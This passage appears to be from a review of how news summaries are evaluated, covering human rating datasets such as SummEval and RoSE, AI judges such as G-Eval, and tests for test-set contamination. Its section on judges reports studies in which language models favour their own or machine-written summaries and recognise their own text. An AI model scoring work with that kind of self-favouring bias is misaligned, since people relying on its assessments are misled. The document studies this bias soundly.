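Asking narrower questions is another way to get agreement. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*, listed key facts for each document and asked people whether a summary contained each one. Agreement was 0.70 on 25 CNN/DailyMail articles, but the annotators could see a language model's answer as they worked, which must have raised agreement somewhat. Across all six kinds of English text in the study, Gemini 1.5 Pro covered the most key facts, at 55%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most faithful, at 89%. Even good models left out nearly half of the key facts, although short summaries have to leave out a lot.

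*Event-based evaluation of abstractive news summarization* (2025) compares the events that models and people include in summaries of the same news article. All the models tested often chose different events from the human writers, which the paper takes as a sign that models struggle to identify the main story. That conclusion also requires comparing human writers with each other, because Kryściński and colleagues' five writers chose largely different sentences from the same articles. A model can therefore differ from one writer without having missed the main story.

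*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Large Language Models in Automated News Article Summarization* (2025) also supports the finding that model size and example summaries matter less than one might expect. Human raters ranked Gemma 2 first, though it has only 9 billion parameters, and adding examples to the prompt gave no consistent advantage.

The finding that publishers' references have low faithfulness has also held up. In *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries*, Gilhuly and Shahzad (2025) had GPT-3.5 write yes-or-no questions about each summary and answer them twice, once from the summary and once from the article. On 6,370 BBC articles from XL-Sum, the two sets of answers matched less often for the references than for any system tested, including TextRank, which copies two sentences from the article and so can hardly contradict it. Scoring below TextRank on this measure is weak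 evidence about a summary's quality, but it does confirm that the references contain material from outside the article.

Liu and colleagues object to checks of this kind because a journalist may add true background that the article lacks. When they let four automatic checkers consult outside sources, human summaries scored higher than the models' by an average of 0.04 to 0.13. The human news summaries in their study, however, beat the models' average even when the checkers could use only the articles, so their lead did not depend on outside knowledge. That result and the hired writers' faithfulness score of 0.93 suggest that CNN/DailyMail's 0.84 comes from using bullet points as summaries and is not typical of summaries people write on request.

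## Testing metrics and AI judges on the two datasets

Researchers can use human ratings of summaries to learn which systems write well and to test metrics. To test a metric, they have people rate every system summary of a fixed set of articles, then check how closely the metric's scores agree with the ratings. The test works equally well for an AI judge, a language model asked to score summaries or choose between them. Once a team publishes its ratings, others can use them to test new metrics and judges without hiring raters. Researchers have built several sets of rated summaries from CNN/DailyMail and Newsroom articles.

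### Agreement by system and by summary

Researchers measure this agreement in two main ways, which can give different verdicts. System-level correlation averages each system's scores over all the articles, then compares the metric's ranking of the systems with people's. Summary-level correlation compares the two rankings of the summaries of a single article, then averages the result over the articles. Let $h_{ij}$ be people's rating of system *j*'s summary of article *i*, $m_{ij}$ the metric's score for it, and $\bar h_j$ and $\bar m_j$ the system's averages. With *n* articles, *k* systems and a correlation coefficient *C*, such as Kendall's tau,

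$$C_{\text{system}}=C\big((\bar h_1,\dots,\bar h_k),(\bar m_1,\dots,\bar m_k)\big)$$

$$C_{\text{summary}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}C\big((h_{i1},\dots,h_{ik}),(m_{i1},\dots,m_{ik})\big)$$

In this invented example, each cell gives people's rating and then the metric's score:

| | System A | System B | System C | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 1 | 5 / 60 | 4 / 30 | 3 / 36 | 0.33 |
| Article 2 | 4 / 30 | 3 / 60 | 2 / 36 | −0.33 |
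| Article 3 | 3 / 42 | 2 / 36 | 1 / 45 | −0.33 |
| Average | 4 / 44 | 3 / 42 | 2 / 39 | 1.00 |

People rank A first, B second and C third on every article. On article 1 the metric gets two of the three pairs right and one wrong, so tau is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. On each of the other two articles it gets only one pair right, so tau is −0.33. The summary-level correlation is the average of the three taus, −0.11, which is slightly worse than guessing. But the metric's average scores put the systems in the right order, so the system-level correlation is 1. This metric might help a developer choose between systems, but not between two summaries of the same article.

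The perfect score could also be luck, since a random ranking of three systems is right one time in six. Some studies pool all the summaries and calculate a single correlation, as *Is ChatGPT a Good NLG Evaluator?* (2023) does for both datasets. Pooling mixes differences between systems with differences between articles, so the results are not comparable with those from either of the other two methods.

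### Newsroom's crowd ratings

Grusky and colleagues collected human ratings because ROUGE alone is unfair to systems that paraphrase. They chose 60 Newsroom articles, 20 each from the extractive, mixed and abstractive subsets, and had seven systems summarise them. Three crowd workers rated each summary for informativeness (whether it captures the key points), relevance (whether its details are consistent with the article), fluency and coherence. Later studies usually call relevance in this sense "consistency" or "faithfulness", and use "relevance" for the choice of important content.

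The table sets the average of the four ratings beside each system's ROUGE-1 on the whole released test set:

| System | Average human rating | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Lead-3 | 4.08 | 30.5 |
| TextRank | 3.81 | 22.8 |
| Pointer-S | 3.73 | 24.5 |
| Pointer-N | 3.50 | 26.0 |
| Pointer-C | 3.46 | 20.3 |
| Fragments | 3.08 | 88.5 |
| Network that cannot copy | 2.40 | 5.9 |

Raters scored Lead-3 highest on all four questions. The Fragments oracle, which uses the reference summary, has almost three times Lead-3's ROUGE-1 score but came sixth. TextRank, which copies complete sentences, scored higher than Pointer-S for fluency (3.87 to 3.56) but slightly lower for informativeness (3.61 to 3.77).

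Tau between the two columns is 0.24. Without Fragments it rises to 0.60, so whether ROUGE looks poor or fairly good depends on one unusual system. Even 0.60 is weak evidence with only the remaining six systems, because two unrelated rankings would agree at least that well about one time in 15. Newsroom's ratings can expose a metric that rewards broken sentences, but they cover too few systems to show which of two reasonable metrics is better.

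### SummEval's experts and crowd workers

*SummEval* is a larger set, built on 100 randomly chosen CNN/DailyMail test articles. It contains ratings of 16 systems from 2017 to 2019, including the pointer-generator, BanditSum, BART and Pegasus. Five crowd workers and three experts rated each summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance (the selection of important content). The experts had all written about summarisation, two for academic conferences and one in an undergraduate thesis.

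The correlation between the experts' scores and the crowd workers' scores was close to zero. One system's summary, about a Buckingham Palace guard who slipped on a manhole cover, says that someone caught the incident on "camera camera camera". The experts gave it 1.7 for fluency and 5.0 for consistency, since it was badly written but true. The crowd workers gave it 2.8 and 3.2. The crowd workers generally gave a summary four similar scores, as if they had formed one overall impression and repeated it.

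Most later work uses the experts' ratings. The experts' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.41 in the first round, lower than the crowd's 0.49. It rose to 0.71 after a second round, in which each expert could see the others' scores while rechecking any of their own that were far from them. Some of that gain came from correcting mistakes and some probably came from deferring to colleagues, so 0.71 overstates how much three independent experts would agree.

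The experts rated the publishers' reference summaries below Lead-3 on all four dimensions. The largest gap was in coherence, where the references scored 3.26 and Lead-3 scored 4.16, as one would expect since the references are bullet points joined together.

The SummEval team then tested a long list of automatic measures against the experts. These are system-level taus, with 11 human summaries of each article as references wherever a measure needs them:

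| Measure | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| ROUGE-3 | 0.22 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| BERTScore F1 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| CHRF (shared character sequences) | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Density | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.29 |

Two unrelated rankings of 16 systems would have a tau above 0.37 or below −0.37 about one time in 20, so many of these figures could be due to chance. Density, which measures only copying, predicted the experts' consistency ratings nearly as well as the best metric did. Systems of that period stayed accurate mainly by copying, so a metric can do well on SummEval's consistency ratings by rewarding copied text but fail on a modern model that states the same facts in its own words.

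### RoSE and the choice of question

Asking for a score from 1 to 5 leaves a lot to the rater. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, broke the task into yes-or-no questions. The researchers themselves split each reference summary into single facts, and crowd workers then checked which of those facts a system's summary contained. From "Police arrested two men in Leeds on Monday", for example, one could take three facts: the arrest, the place and the day. A summary that leaves out the day scores 2/3. If *A* is the set of facts and $A_s$ the subset found in summary *s*, the score is

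$$f(s)=\frac{|A_s|}{|A|}$$

The resulting collection, RoSE, includes 12 systems' summaries of 500 CNN/DailyMail test articles, with about 11 facts per article. Agreement between crowd workers was 0.76, compared with 0.49 among SummEval's crowd workers. The best systems included fewer than 45% of the facts in the references.

A longer summary has room for more facts, so the team also calculated a score with a penalty for exceeding the reference's length. For example, the systems GSum and GLOBAL have nearly equal ROUGE-1 scores, at 45.5 and 45.2, but GSum's summaries are 40% longer and contain 44.5% of the facts, compared with 36.4% for GLOBAL's. With the penalty, their fact scores are 34.9 and 34.1.

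RoSE also has enough articles to estimate how often smaller studies would detect a difference between systems. Recent human evaluations typically used 50 to 100 articles. If two systems differ by one or two points of ROUGE-1 recall, a study with 100 articles has only about a 20% chance of detecting a significant difference in their fact scores, and a study with 500 articles has only about a 50% chance.

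On 100 of the articles, the researchers compared this method with three ways of asking for a score from 1 to 5. Raters saw the summary alone, the summary with the article, or the summary with the reference:

| What raters judged | GPT-3 | BRIO | Reference summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary alone | 3.72 | 3.51 | 2.85 |
| Summary with the article | 3.76 | 3.49 | 2.94 |
| Summary with the reference | 2.74 | 3.07 | – |
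| Share of the reference's facts | 0.27 | 0.43 | – |

People who had the article preferred GPT-3, as in Goyal and colleagues' study of 2022 news, but so did people who had not seen the article and so could not know what the summary left out. Among the 12 fine-tuned systems, scores given with and without the article correlated at 0.93, and scores given with the article correlated at 0.88 with summary length. In a small check on four raters, a rater's score without the article predicted that rater's score with it better than other raters' scores did. Raters with the article therefore seem to have judged style and length as much as content.

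Which metric looks good also depends on what raters are asked. ROUGE-1's system-level tau with the ratings was 0.84 when raters compared summaries with the reference and −0.21 when they compared them with the article. *Is ChatGPT a Good NLG Evaluator?* likewise notes that word-counting metrics have an advantage in an evaluation where people compared summaries with a reference. A published correlation is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the raters compared the summaries with.

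### G-Eval and the first AI judges

Researchers tried AI judges partly to save money. *Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT* (2023) puts the cost of assessing all 1,600 SummEval summaries with ChatGPT at about $3.20, and estimates that using people would cost 10 to 20 times as much.

The best-known early judge is G-Eval, which Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) tested with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The prompt describes the task and defines one quality, such as coherence. The model writes a list of evaluation steps, such as identifying the article's key points and checking that the summary covers them in a logical order. It then receives those steps with the article and summary and gives a score from 1 to 5.

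Models usually answer with a whole number and choose the same one very often, so many summaries tie. G-Eval therefore uses the probability of each answer. If $p(s)$ is the probability that the model gives score *s*, the final score is

$$\text{score}=\sum_{s=1}^{5}p(s)\,s$$

GPT-4's probabilities were not available, so the researchers asked it 20 times and used each answer's share of the total as an estimate of its probability. Twelve 3s and eight 4s, for example, give a score of 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 4 = 3.4.

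On SummEval, G-Eval's summary-level agreement with the experts was much better than ROUGE's. The figures are Spearman correlations, which compare rankings and run from −1 to 1, averaged over the four dimensions:

| Metric or judge | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.19 |
| BERTScore | 0.23 |
| BARTScore | 0.39 |
| G-Eval with GPT-3.5 | 0.40 |
| UniEval, a trained evaluator | 0.47 |
| G-Eval with GPT-4 | 0.51 |

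Most of the gain came from the stronger model. Replacing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 lowered the correlation by 0.11, while leaving out the evaluation steps and using whole-number scores each lowered it by only 0.01. Changing the questions can help more than the evaluation steps or finer scores did. *Check-Eval* (2024), which has the model work through a checklist, raised the correlation for consistency from G-Eval's 0.51 to 0.61.

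The result did not carry over to RoSE. When Liu, Fabbri and colleagues tested G-Eval with GPT-4 on RoSE's CNN/DailyMail summaries, it had a summary-level tau of 0.27, compared with 0.47 for ROUGE-1. At the system level the two were almost equal, at 0.78 and 0.79. One explanation is that RoSE's ratings count facts from the reference, and ROUGE counts words from the same reference. This would put the AI judge at a disadvantage on RoSE, as ROUGE is on SummEval.

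Another possibility is that GPT-4 was trained on SummEval's ratings, which had been public since 2020. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) used RoSE partly because its ratings were very unlikely to be in the training data of OpenAI's models. The type of rating is enough to explain the reversal, but a test on SummEval alone cannot rule out that GPT-4 had memorised the ratings.

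### Detecting unsupported statements

Other ratings cover only faithfulness. Liu, Iter and colleagues also used QAGS, a collection of summaries from CNN/DailyMail and XSum that people had checked against the articles. It allows a comparison between AI judges and specialised detectors such as FactCC. The figures are again Spearman correlations:

| Method | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-2 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
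| FactCC | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| G-Eval with GPT-3.5 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| UniEval | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| BARTScore | 0.68 | 0.16 |
| G-Eval with GPT-4 | 0.69 | 0.54 |

BARTScore looks as good as GPT-4 on CNN/DailyMail but is hardly better than ROUGE-2 on XSum, where summaries reword far more. It gives higher scores to copied text because such text is highly probable given the article. Copied text was also usually true in CNN/DailyMail summaries of that period, so a metric that detected copying could appear to detect errors, as on SummEval. Current models reword more than the systems of that period did, so the XSum column is probably the better guide to how well a detector will work on their summaries.

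### Can ratings of weak systems validate judges of strong ones?

SummEval collected new ratings because researchers had been testing metrics on much weaker systems from DUC and its successor. It cites a 2019 study by Peyrard that found standard metrics agreed with one another on summaries of that quality but disagreed on better ones. SummEval's own systems are now at least seven years old, so the same objection applies to it.

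A correlation depends on how much the summaries differ as well as on how good the judge is. Suppose a judge's score is a summary's true quality plus a random error. If $\sigma_q$ is the standard deviation of true quality and $\sigma_e$ that of the error, the correlation between score and quality is

$$r=\frac{\sigma_q}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}}$$

When both are 1, *r* is 0.71. If every system improves until $\sigma_q$ is 0.3, *r* falls to 0.29 for the same judge with the same errors. A high correlation on a mixture of good and terrible summaries therefore doesn't show that a judge can choose between two good ones.

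RoSE contains direct evidence of this. The researchers sorted all 66 pairs of its 12 systems by the difference in their fact scores and divided them into six groups of 11. In the three groups with the largest differences, both ROUGE-1 and G-Eval with GPT-4 ordered every pair correctly. In the group with the smallest differences, each ordered six of the 11 pairs correctly, about the number expected by chance. The human ranking of such close systems is also uncertain, so even a perfect judge might have missed a few.

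The experts in SummEval gave most systems nearly full marks for consistency. The paper lists their average ratings for 17 sets of summaries, including Lead-3 and two versions of Pegasus, and 12 are above 4.8 out of 5. In *Large Language Models are Not Yet Human-Level Evaluators for Abstractive Summarization* (2023), GPT-4 gave one system full marks for consistency on all 100 articles, which made a correlation impossible to calculate. That paper calls GPT-4 overly generous for this, but the experts' average for the system was 4.96, so GPT-4 was nearly right. The paper's more serious criticism is that GPT-4 marked summaries down for faults unrelated to the quality being rated.

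Newer ratings help, though they have their own weak systems. Min and colleagues had people check summaries by six large language models from 2024 and two older models, BART and mT5. They then measured how well four judges' scores matched the human labels. These are Pearson correlations, which compare the scores themselves, for English texts of six kinds. News from CNN/DailyMail makes up a sixth of the documents:

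| Judge | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.55 |

No judge was best at everything. The correlations probably overstate how good all four judges are, because mT5's faithfulness score was only 12%, while the six large models all scored between 84% and 89%. Recognising mT5's summaries as bad is easy and raises any judge's correlation. Gilhuly and Shahzad similarly conclude from earlier research that AI judges can tell good summaries from bad ones but can't tell which of the good ones is best.

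The human labels are also now made with help from language models. Min and colleagues' annotators read Llama agents' arguments for and against the faithfulness of each summary sentence before labelling it. The team chose this format because of problems with an earlier benchmark, UniSumEval, which showed annotators a single model's verdict. When two experts rechecked a sample of UniSumEval's labels, 95% of the wrong ones matched that verdict. In the same check, the new labels were 93% accurate and UniSumEval's were 80% accurate. An AI judge tested on labels like UniSumEval's would get credit for making the same mistakes as the model shown to annotators.

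Old ratings are still useful as a minimum test. An AI judge that gives "camera camera camera" a good score is not worth trying on harder cases. But passing that test is not enough to justify replacing human raters, as some researchers now do. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) compared methods of predicting which of 20 models would write the best summary of an article. It used 48 difficult CNN/DailyMail articles and treated an AI judge's scores for faithfulness, coverage, clarity and conciseness as the correct answers. This is reasonable for comparing prediction methods, which only need a fixed target. A claim that one of the 20 models is the best summariser would need evidence that the judge can distinguish between strong models.

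### Do judges favour machine-written summaries?

Averaging over many articles reduces random errors in a judge's scores but doesn't remove a consistent preference for one kind of writer. Liu, Iter and colleagues checked G-Eval for such a preference, using summaries that Zhang and colleagues had collected from hired writers and GPT-3.5. With GPT-4 as the judge, G-Eval gave GPT-3.5's summaries higher average scores even when human readers had preferred the writer's. The gap was small, with all the averages between 3.75 and 4. The human verdicts were also unreliable, because the readers barely agreed with one another.

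A judge might also favour its own summaries over those of other models. *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators* (2023) tested for this using SummEval and RoSE. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked whether models favour their own text because they can recognise it. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise 1,000 articles from CNN/DailyMail and 1,000 from XSum. Each model then compared pairs of summaries, one of them its own, and judged separately which was better and which it had written.

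The order of the two summaries strongly affected the models' choices. When the researchers swapped them, GPT-4 changed its answer about which summary was better or which it had written 25% of the time, GPT-3.5 58% and Llama 2 89%. They therefore asked every question in both orders and averaged the model's confidence.

All three models tended to choose their own summaries. The researchers had no human ratings of the pairs, but they could detect favouritism by adding together two models' confidence in their own summaries. For example, if GPT-4 is 70% confident that its summaries are better than GPT-3.5's, and GPT-3.5 is 60% confident of the reverse, the total is 130%. With unbiased judges it would be about 100%. The total was above 100% for every pair of models in the study.

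GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. Training on 500 articles raised GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 above 90%, and the better a model became at recognising its summaries, the more strongly it preferred them. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as comparing length or counting vowels, showed the same relationship. The researchers ruled out better summaries after training as the explanation, but they say the correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference. They also labelled each summary with an author, sometimes the wrong one. On XSum, both GPT models switched their preference to whichever summary was labelled as their own, but on CNN/DailyMail the labels made no clear difference.

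Not all later models favour their own summaries. In Min and colleagues' tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated its own summaries higher than the other judges did, while Llama 3.1 rated its own lower.

Panickssery and colleagues found that models preferred their own summaries most strongly when the alternative was the human summary. This is their least convincing evidence of bias, because the human summaries were the publishers' references. Human raters also preferred an instruction-tuned GPT-3's summaries to CNN/DailyMail references, so an unbiased judge would often prefer the model's summary too.

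The same difficulty affects a newer study, *Blind to the Human Touch* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). It tested nine judges with between 1 and 12 billion parameters, including versions of Gemma 3 and Llama 3, and GPT-4o mini, whose size is an outside estimate. Each judge read an article and chose between its reference summary and one by a language model. Each judge compared the summaries in both orders, and the researchers counted a choice only if it stayed the same. They measured how similar the two summaries were by averaging two ROUGE scores and two scores from BLEU, which, like ROUGE, counts shared word sequences.

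The judges rarely chose the human summary. Eight of the nine chose the machine summary more often as its overlap with the human one fell, even when a Gemma model with only 1 billion parameters wrote it. As overlap rose, they more often picked whichever summary came first or last. For the high-overlap examples, the team had models rephrase the human summaries while keeping long phrases. The two summaries in these pairs have nearly the same content, so it is not surprising that the judges had no clear preference.

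To stop length from influencing the judges, Fang and colleagues kept only articles with reference summaries of 95 to 105 words and asked the models for summaries of about 100 words. That left 286 articles from CNN/DailyMail and 276 from WikiSum, which is not a news dataset. The remaining CNN/DailyMail references are not typical of that dataset, because they are nearly twice the average length and most are long lists of bullet points.

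Poor references could produce much of the pattern even if the judges were unbiased. If a reference includes a stray link, omits the main news or adds facts that aren't in the article, a competent machine summary will share few words with it, and a careful human reader will also prefer the machine's. Low overlap would then indicate a bad reference. Fang and colleagues note that they had only one human summary per article and suggest collecting several. Measuring bias would also require careful readers to choose between the same pairs of summaries, because the judges' preference is biased only to the extent that those readers don't share it.

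## Test articles that models have already seen

A test score should show how a model handles text that is new to it. Researchers could be sure of this for the pointer-generator of 2017 because they trained it only on the training articles. Large language models learn from collections of web pages that may include the test articles, the reference summaries or both, and developers often don't disclose which pages they used.

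### Three kinds of exposure

A model may have read a test article without its reference summary. Familiar names and events could make the article easier to summarise, or lead the model to add facts from other coverage. But the model can't learn from the article alone which facts the publisher chose for the bullet points.

If a model has seen an article and its reference summary together, it could recite the reference and get a very high ROUGE score. Human raters would not score the recited summary as highly, because they rate CNN/DailyMail's references poorly. Recitation would therefore distort comparisons based on ROUGE more than those based on human ratings.

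Developers may also deliberately train a model on the dataset's training split, often as one of many tasks in instruction tuning. This is legitimate, since fine-tuned models depend on it. But the model learns the usual length, wording and choice of facts in the references, which can raise its ROUGE scores even on articles it has never seen. It is then unfair to compare it with a model that has only an instruction to follow.

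Researchers disagree about which of these to call contamination. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley, 2024) uses the word only for leaks that reveal something about the answer to a test item. That excludes the training split and test articles without their reference summaries. Other researchers do count test articles alone as contamination.

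### How likely exposure is

CNN/DailyMail's test articles date from April 2015, so any later crawl of the web could contain them. CNN and the Daily Mail showed the bullet points on the same page as the article, so a copy of the page can give a model both. Newsroom's descriptions are in the page's code, and programs that extract the visible text usually discard that code, so a crawl is more likely to pick up a Newsroom article without its reference summary.

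Copies of the same text are common in training data. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's In My Big Data?*, found that about half the documents in RedPajama, an open training collection, were duplicates. Golchin and Surdeanu (2023), in *Time Travel in LLMs*, point out that developers can exclude a dataset's official files fairly easily, but have almost no control over copies elsewhere on the web.

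Direct searches have nevertheless found little of CNN/DailyMail in training data. *PEGASUS* (2019), which introduced the summarisation model of that name, searched C4, a large collection of web text, for documents containing at least 80% of a test reference's word pairs. Only XSum had significant overlap, at 15% to 20% of its test set, and removing those items changed ROUGE by no more than 1%.

XSum stands out because its references are the opening sentences of BBC articles, so any complete copy of an article includes the reference. A CNN article contains only about 46% of the word pairs in its bullet points, well below the 80% cut-off, so the search would have missed an article copied without its bullet points. The search is good evidence that articles were rarely accompanied by their summaries in C4, but it doesn't show that the articles themselves were rare. Training collections have also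 grown a great deal since 2019.

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) searched C4 for exact matches of target texts and found between 1.87% and 24.88% of them, depending on the dataset. It found no case where putting a dataset online had leaked inputs and answers together.

### What exposure does to ROUGE

Palavalli and colleagues tested the effect directly on CNN/DailyMail. They gave GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019, extra training on the test pairs, then fine-tuned it on training pairs and scored it on the test articles. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with the same number of other CNN/DailyMail pairs in place of the test pairs. The figures are ROUGE-1, averaged over three runs:

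| Extra training before fine-tuning | From the test set | From other CNN/DailyMail pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Articles with their references | 29.84 | 29.81 |
| References only | 28.34 | 28.87 |
| Articles with summaries by GPT-3.5 | 31.31 | 31.16 |

Without extra training, the model scored 27.22 on ROUGE-1. Training on the test pairs raised that by 2.6 points, but training on other pairs from the same dataset raised it just as much. Nearly all the gain therefore came from learning the general features of CNN/DailyMail. On ROUGE-L, training on the test pairs scored 0.6 points higher than training on the other pairs, so memorisation may also have had a small effect.

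However, GPT-2 memorised poorly. Even after fine-tuning on the test pairs themselves, it scored only 33.60, whereas a model that could recite the references would score close to 100. Palavalli and colleagues note that models memorise more when they are larger or see repeated copies of a text. The experiment shows that familiarity with the dataset can raise scores without recall of the test items, but it can't show how much a current model would gain from having seen them.

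T0, the instruction-tuned model that Goyal and colleagues compared with GPT-3, provides a natural experiment on the third kind of exposure. Its training included CNN/DailyMail and XSum but not Newsroom. The comparisons below are with GPT-3, which as far as the researchers knew had not trained on any of these datasets, and with versions of Pegasus fine-tuned on each one:

| Test set | Did T0 train on the dataset? | T0's ROUGE-1 | Difference from GPT-3 | Difference from Pegasus |
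|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | yes | 35.1 | +3.2 | +0.2 |
| Daily Mail | yes | 43.0 | +4.3 | −2.8 |
| XSum | yes | 44.2 | +15.4 | −3.8 |
| Newsroom | no | 25.6 | −1.8 | −13.6 |

T0 beat GPT-3 on all three datasets it had trained on but lost on Newsroom, which it had not trained on. The same was true for ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L. T0 also stayed within four points of Pegasus on the first three test sets but fell nearly 14 points behind on Newsroom, where only Pegasus had been trained on the style of the references.

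Memorised test items probably don't explain T0's lead. T0 is built on T5, which was originally trained on C4, and C4 contained few CNN/DailyMail references. The overlap with XSum was larger, but removing the overlapping items barely changed Pegasus's score, while T0 led GPT-3 by 15 points.

T0's summaries of news from 2022, which it cannot have seen, also suggest that it had learned a style. New words made up 16.4% of its summaries of CNN articles and 26.3% of its summaries of BBC articles, in line with XSum's heavier rewording. GPT-3's share was about 16% for both. T0's prompts were written for the two datasets, which probably helped it switch styles. Even so, readers most often chose its summaries of the CNN articles as the worst.

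Newsroom is the only unfamiliar dataset in this comparison, and it differs from the others in many ways. T0 is also much smaller than GPT-3, which could explain why it did slightly worse on Newsroom, but not why it did better on the other three datasets.

### Testing a model for exposure

When developers keep their training data secret, outsiders have to look for signs of memorisation in the model's behaviour. One method is to give the model the start of a test item and ask for the rest. Golchin and Surdeanu do this with ten items from each split, using a prompt that names the dataset and the split. They count the split as seen if GPT-4 judges that the model has completed one item exactly or two almost exactly.

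This rule agreed with human experts on 27 of 28 combinations of model and split, but the experts were also judging from the completions and didn't know what was in the training data. For GPT-4, the test flagged XSum's test split but not its training split, a difference that means little with only ten items from each. In a later run on 100 items from the XSum test split, GPT-4 completed 7%, and at that rate a sample of ten would contain no matches about half the time.

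Completion tests can also give false alarms, because the end of a sentence is often easy to guess. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) reports that when models received 80% of a text, even a strict exact-match rule flagged 8.6% of items they had not seen. It recommends giving no more than 60% and leaving at least 15 words to complete. These figures come from mathematics problems. The advice would be hard to follow for Newsroom, whose descriptions average 27 words, because giving 60% would leave only about 11. An average CNN/DailyMail summary would leave about 21.

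Models may also refuse to recite text that they could recognise. *Data Contamination Quiz* (Golchin and Surdeanu, 2023) therefore turns the test into a multiple-choice question. One option is the original text, three are versions with some words replaced by synonyms, and the last is "none of these". In an XSum example, Premier Inn "is investing £35m" in hotels in the original and "is allocating" the money in one alternative. To allow for models that favour certain letters, Golchin and Surdeanu first ran the quiz without any originals, then put the originals in the positions the model seldom chose.

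They checked the quiz by training GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on known texts. The quiz detected 70% to 88% of the texts the models had seen. It wrongly flagged at most 5% of the texts when a model had seen none of them, but 10% to 26% of the unseen texts when the model had seen the other half. On XSum's test references, GPT-4 picked the original 95% of the time, GPT-3.5 79% and Llama 2 11%.

GPT-4's 95% is less certain than those error rates suggest, because they come from two other models. GPT-4 also wrote the reworded options, and other research found that it can often recognise its own text, so it may have ruled them out without remembering the original. Even if it did remember an XSum reference, it could have seen the text on the BBC's own page rather than in the dataset. Neither of Golchin and Surdeanu's papers tested CNN/DailyMail or Newsroom.

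A third group of tests measures how predictable a text is to the model, since a model predicts memorised text unusually well. *Estimating Contamination via Perplexity* (2023) compared XSum with BBC articles from June 2023 and found signs of memorisation in every model it tested. But a model can also predict an ordinary sentence well without having seen it before. *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2026) found that tests of whether a model had seen a text did no better than chance on single passages from Wikipedia and scientific papers.

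Pooling many passages from one dataset gives a clearer signal. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, measure how well a model predicts each text on its own, and again after another text from the same dataset. The extra example usually helps if the dataset is new to the model, but can disrupt its recall of memorised text. If $\Delta(x_i)$ is the change in the average log-probability of text $x_i$ when the example is added, the score for a dataset of *N* texts is the share that became harder to predict:

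$$S=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\Delta(x_i)<0]$$

Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, adapted this idea for models that reveal only their output, and compared the methods on 11 models with known training data. AUC is the chance that a test gives a dataset the model has seen a higher score than one it has not, so 0.5 is guessing:

| Method | AUC | Seen datasets detected, with 5% false alarms |
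|---|---|---|
| Average predictability | 0.59 | 12% |
| Predictability of the least likely words (Min-K%) | 0.60 | 13% |
| Predictability adjusted for how well the text compresses | 0.76 | 15% |
| Zawalski and colleagues' method (CoDeC) | 0.96 | 70% |
| Lau and colleagues' method | 0.95 | 89% |

If a model has trained on some questions from a benchmark, CoDeC also gives it a high score on questions from that benchmark that it has never seen. Zawalski and colleagues consider this useful because it detects specialisation of any kind. But a model that had legitimately trained on CNN/DailyMail's training split could look as if it had seen the test set.

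Comparing a model's scores on original and reworded test items can show whether it was trained on leaked test items or only on the legitimate split. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) found that models trained on leaked items had an average advantage of 0.187 on the original wording, after correction against a clean model. For models trained on the legitimate split, the difference was −0.012, which is practically zero. The method fails if the leaked copy was itself reworded.

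Ordinary summaries provide some evidence of whether a model is reciting the CNN/DailyMail references. *NexusSum* (2025) checked a Mistral model by counting the word sequences its summaries shared with the references of four narrative datasets. At most 2% of four-word sequences matched, and the paper concluded that contamination was negligible. That count wouldn't work for news, because the summary and the reference both copy from the article. Words that are not in the article are a better clue, and fewer than 5% of those in Llama 3.1's CNN/DailyMail summaries matched new words in the references. Nearly all would have matched if the model had been reciting the references, so Llama 3.1 wasn't doing that when asked for a summary, though it may still have seen the test set.

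Some newer models do reproduce test sets from memory. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four base models a few solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced other test items word for word, including 96% of the programming problems in HumanEval with their solutions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%. None of the paper's 20 benchmarks was for summarisation, but the results differed so much between models that finding no memorised test items in one is little evidence that another has none.

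### New articles and withheld ones

The simplest remedy is to test models on articles published after their training ended. Goyal and colleagues did this with CNN and BBC news from 2022, and *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* added BBC articles from early 2024 to three older test sets. This remedy is temporary, since models released in 2026 may well have trained on both collections.

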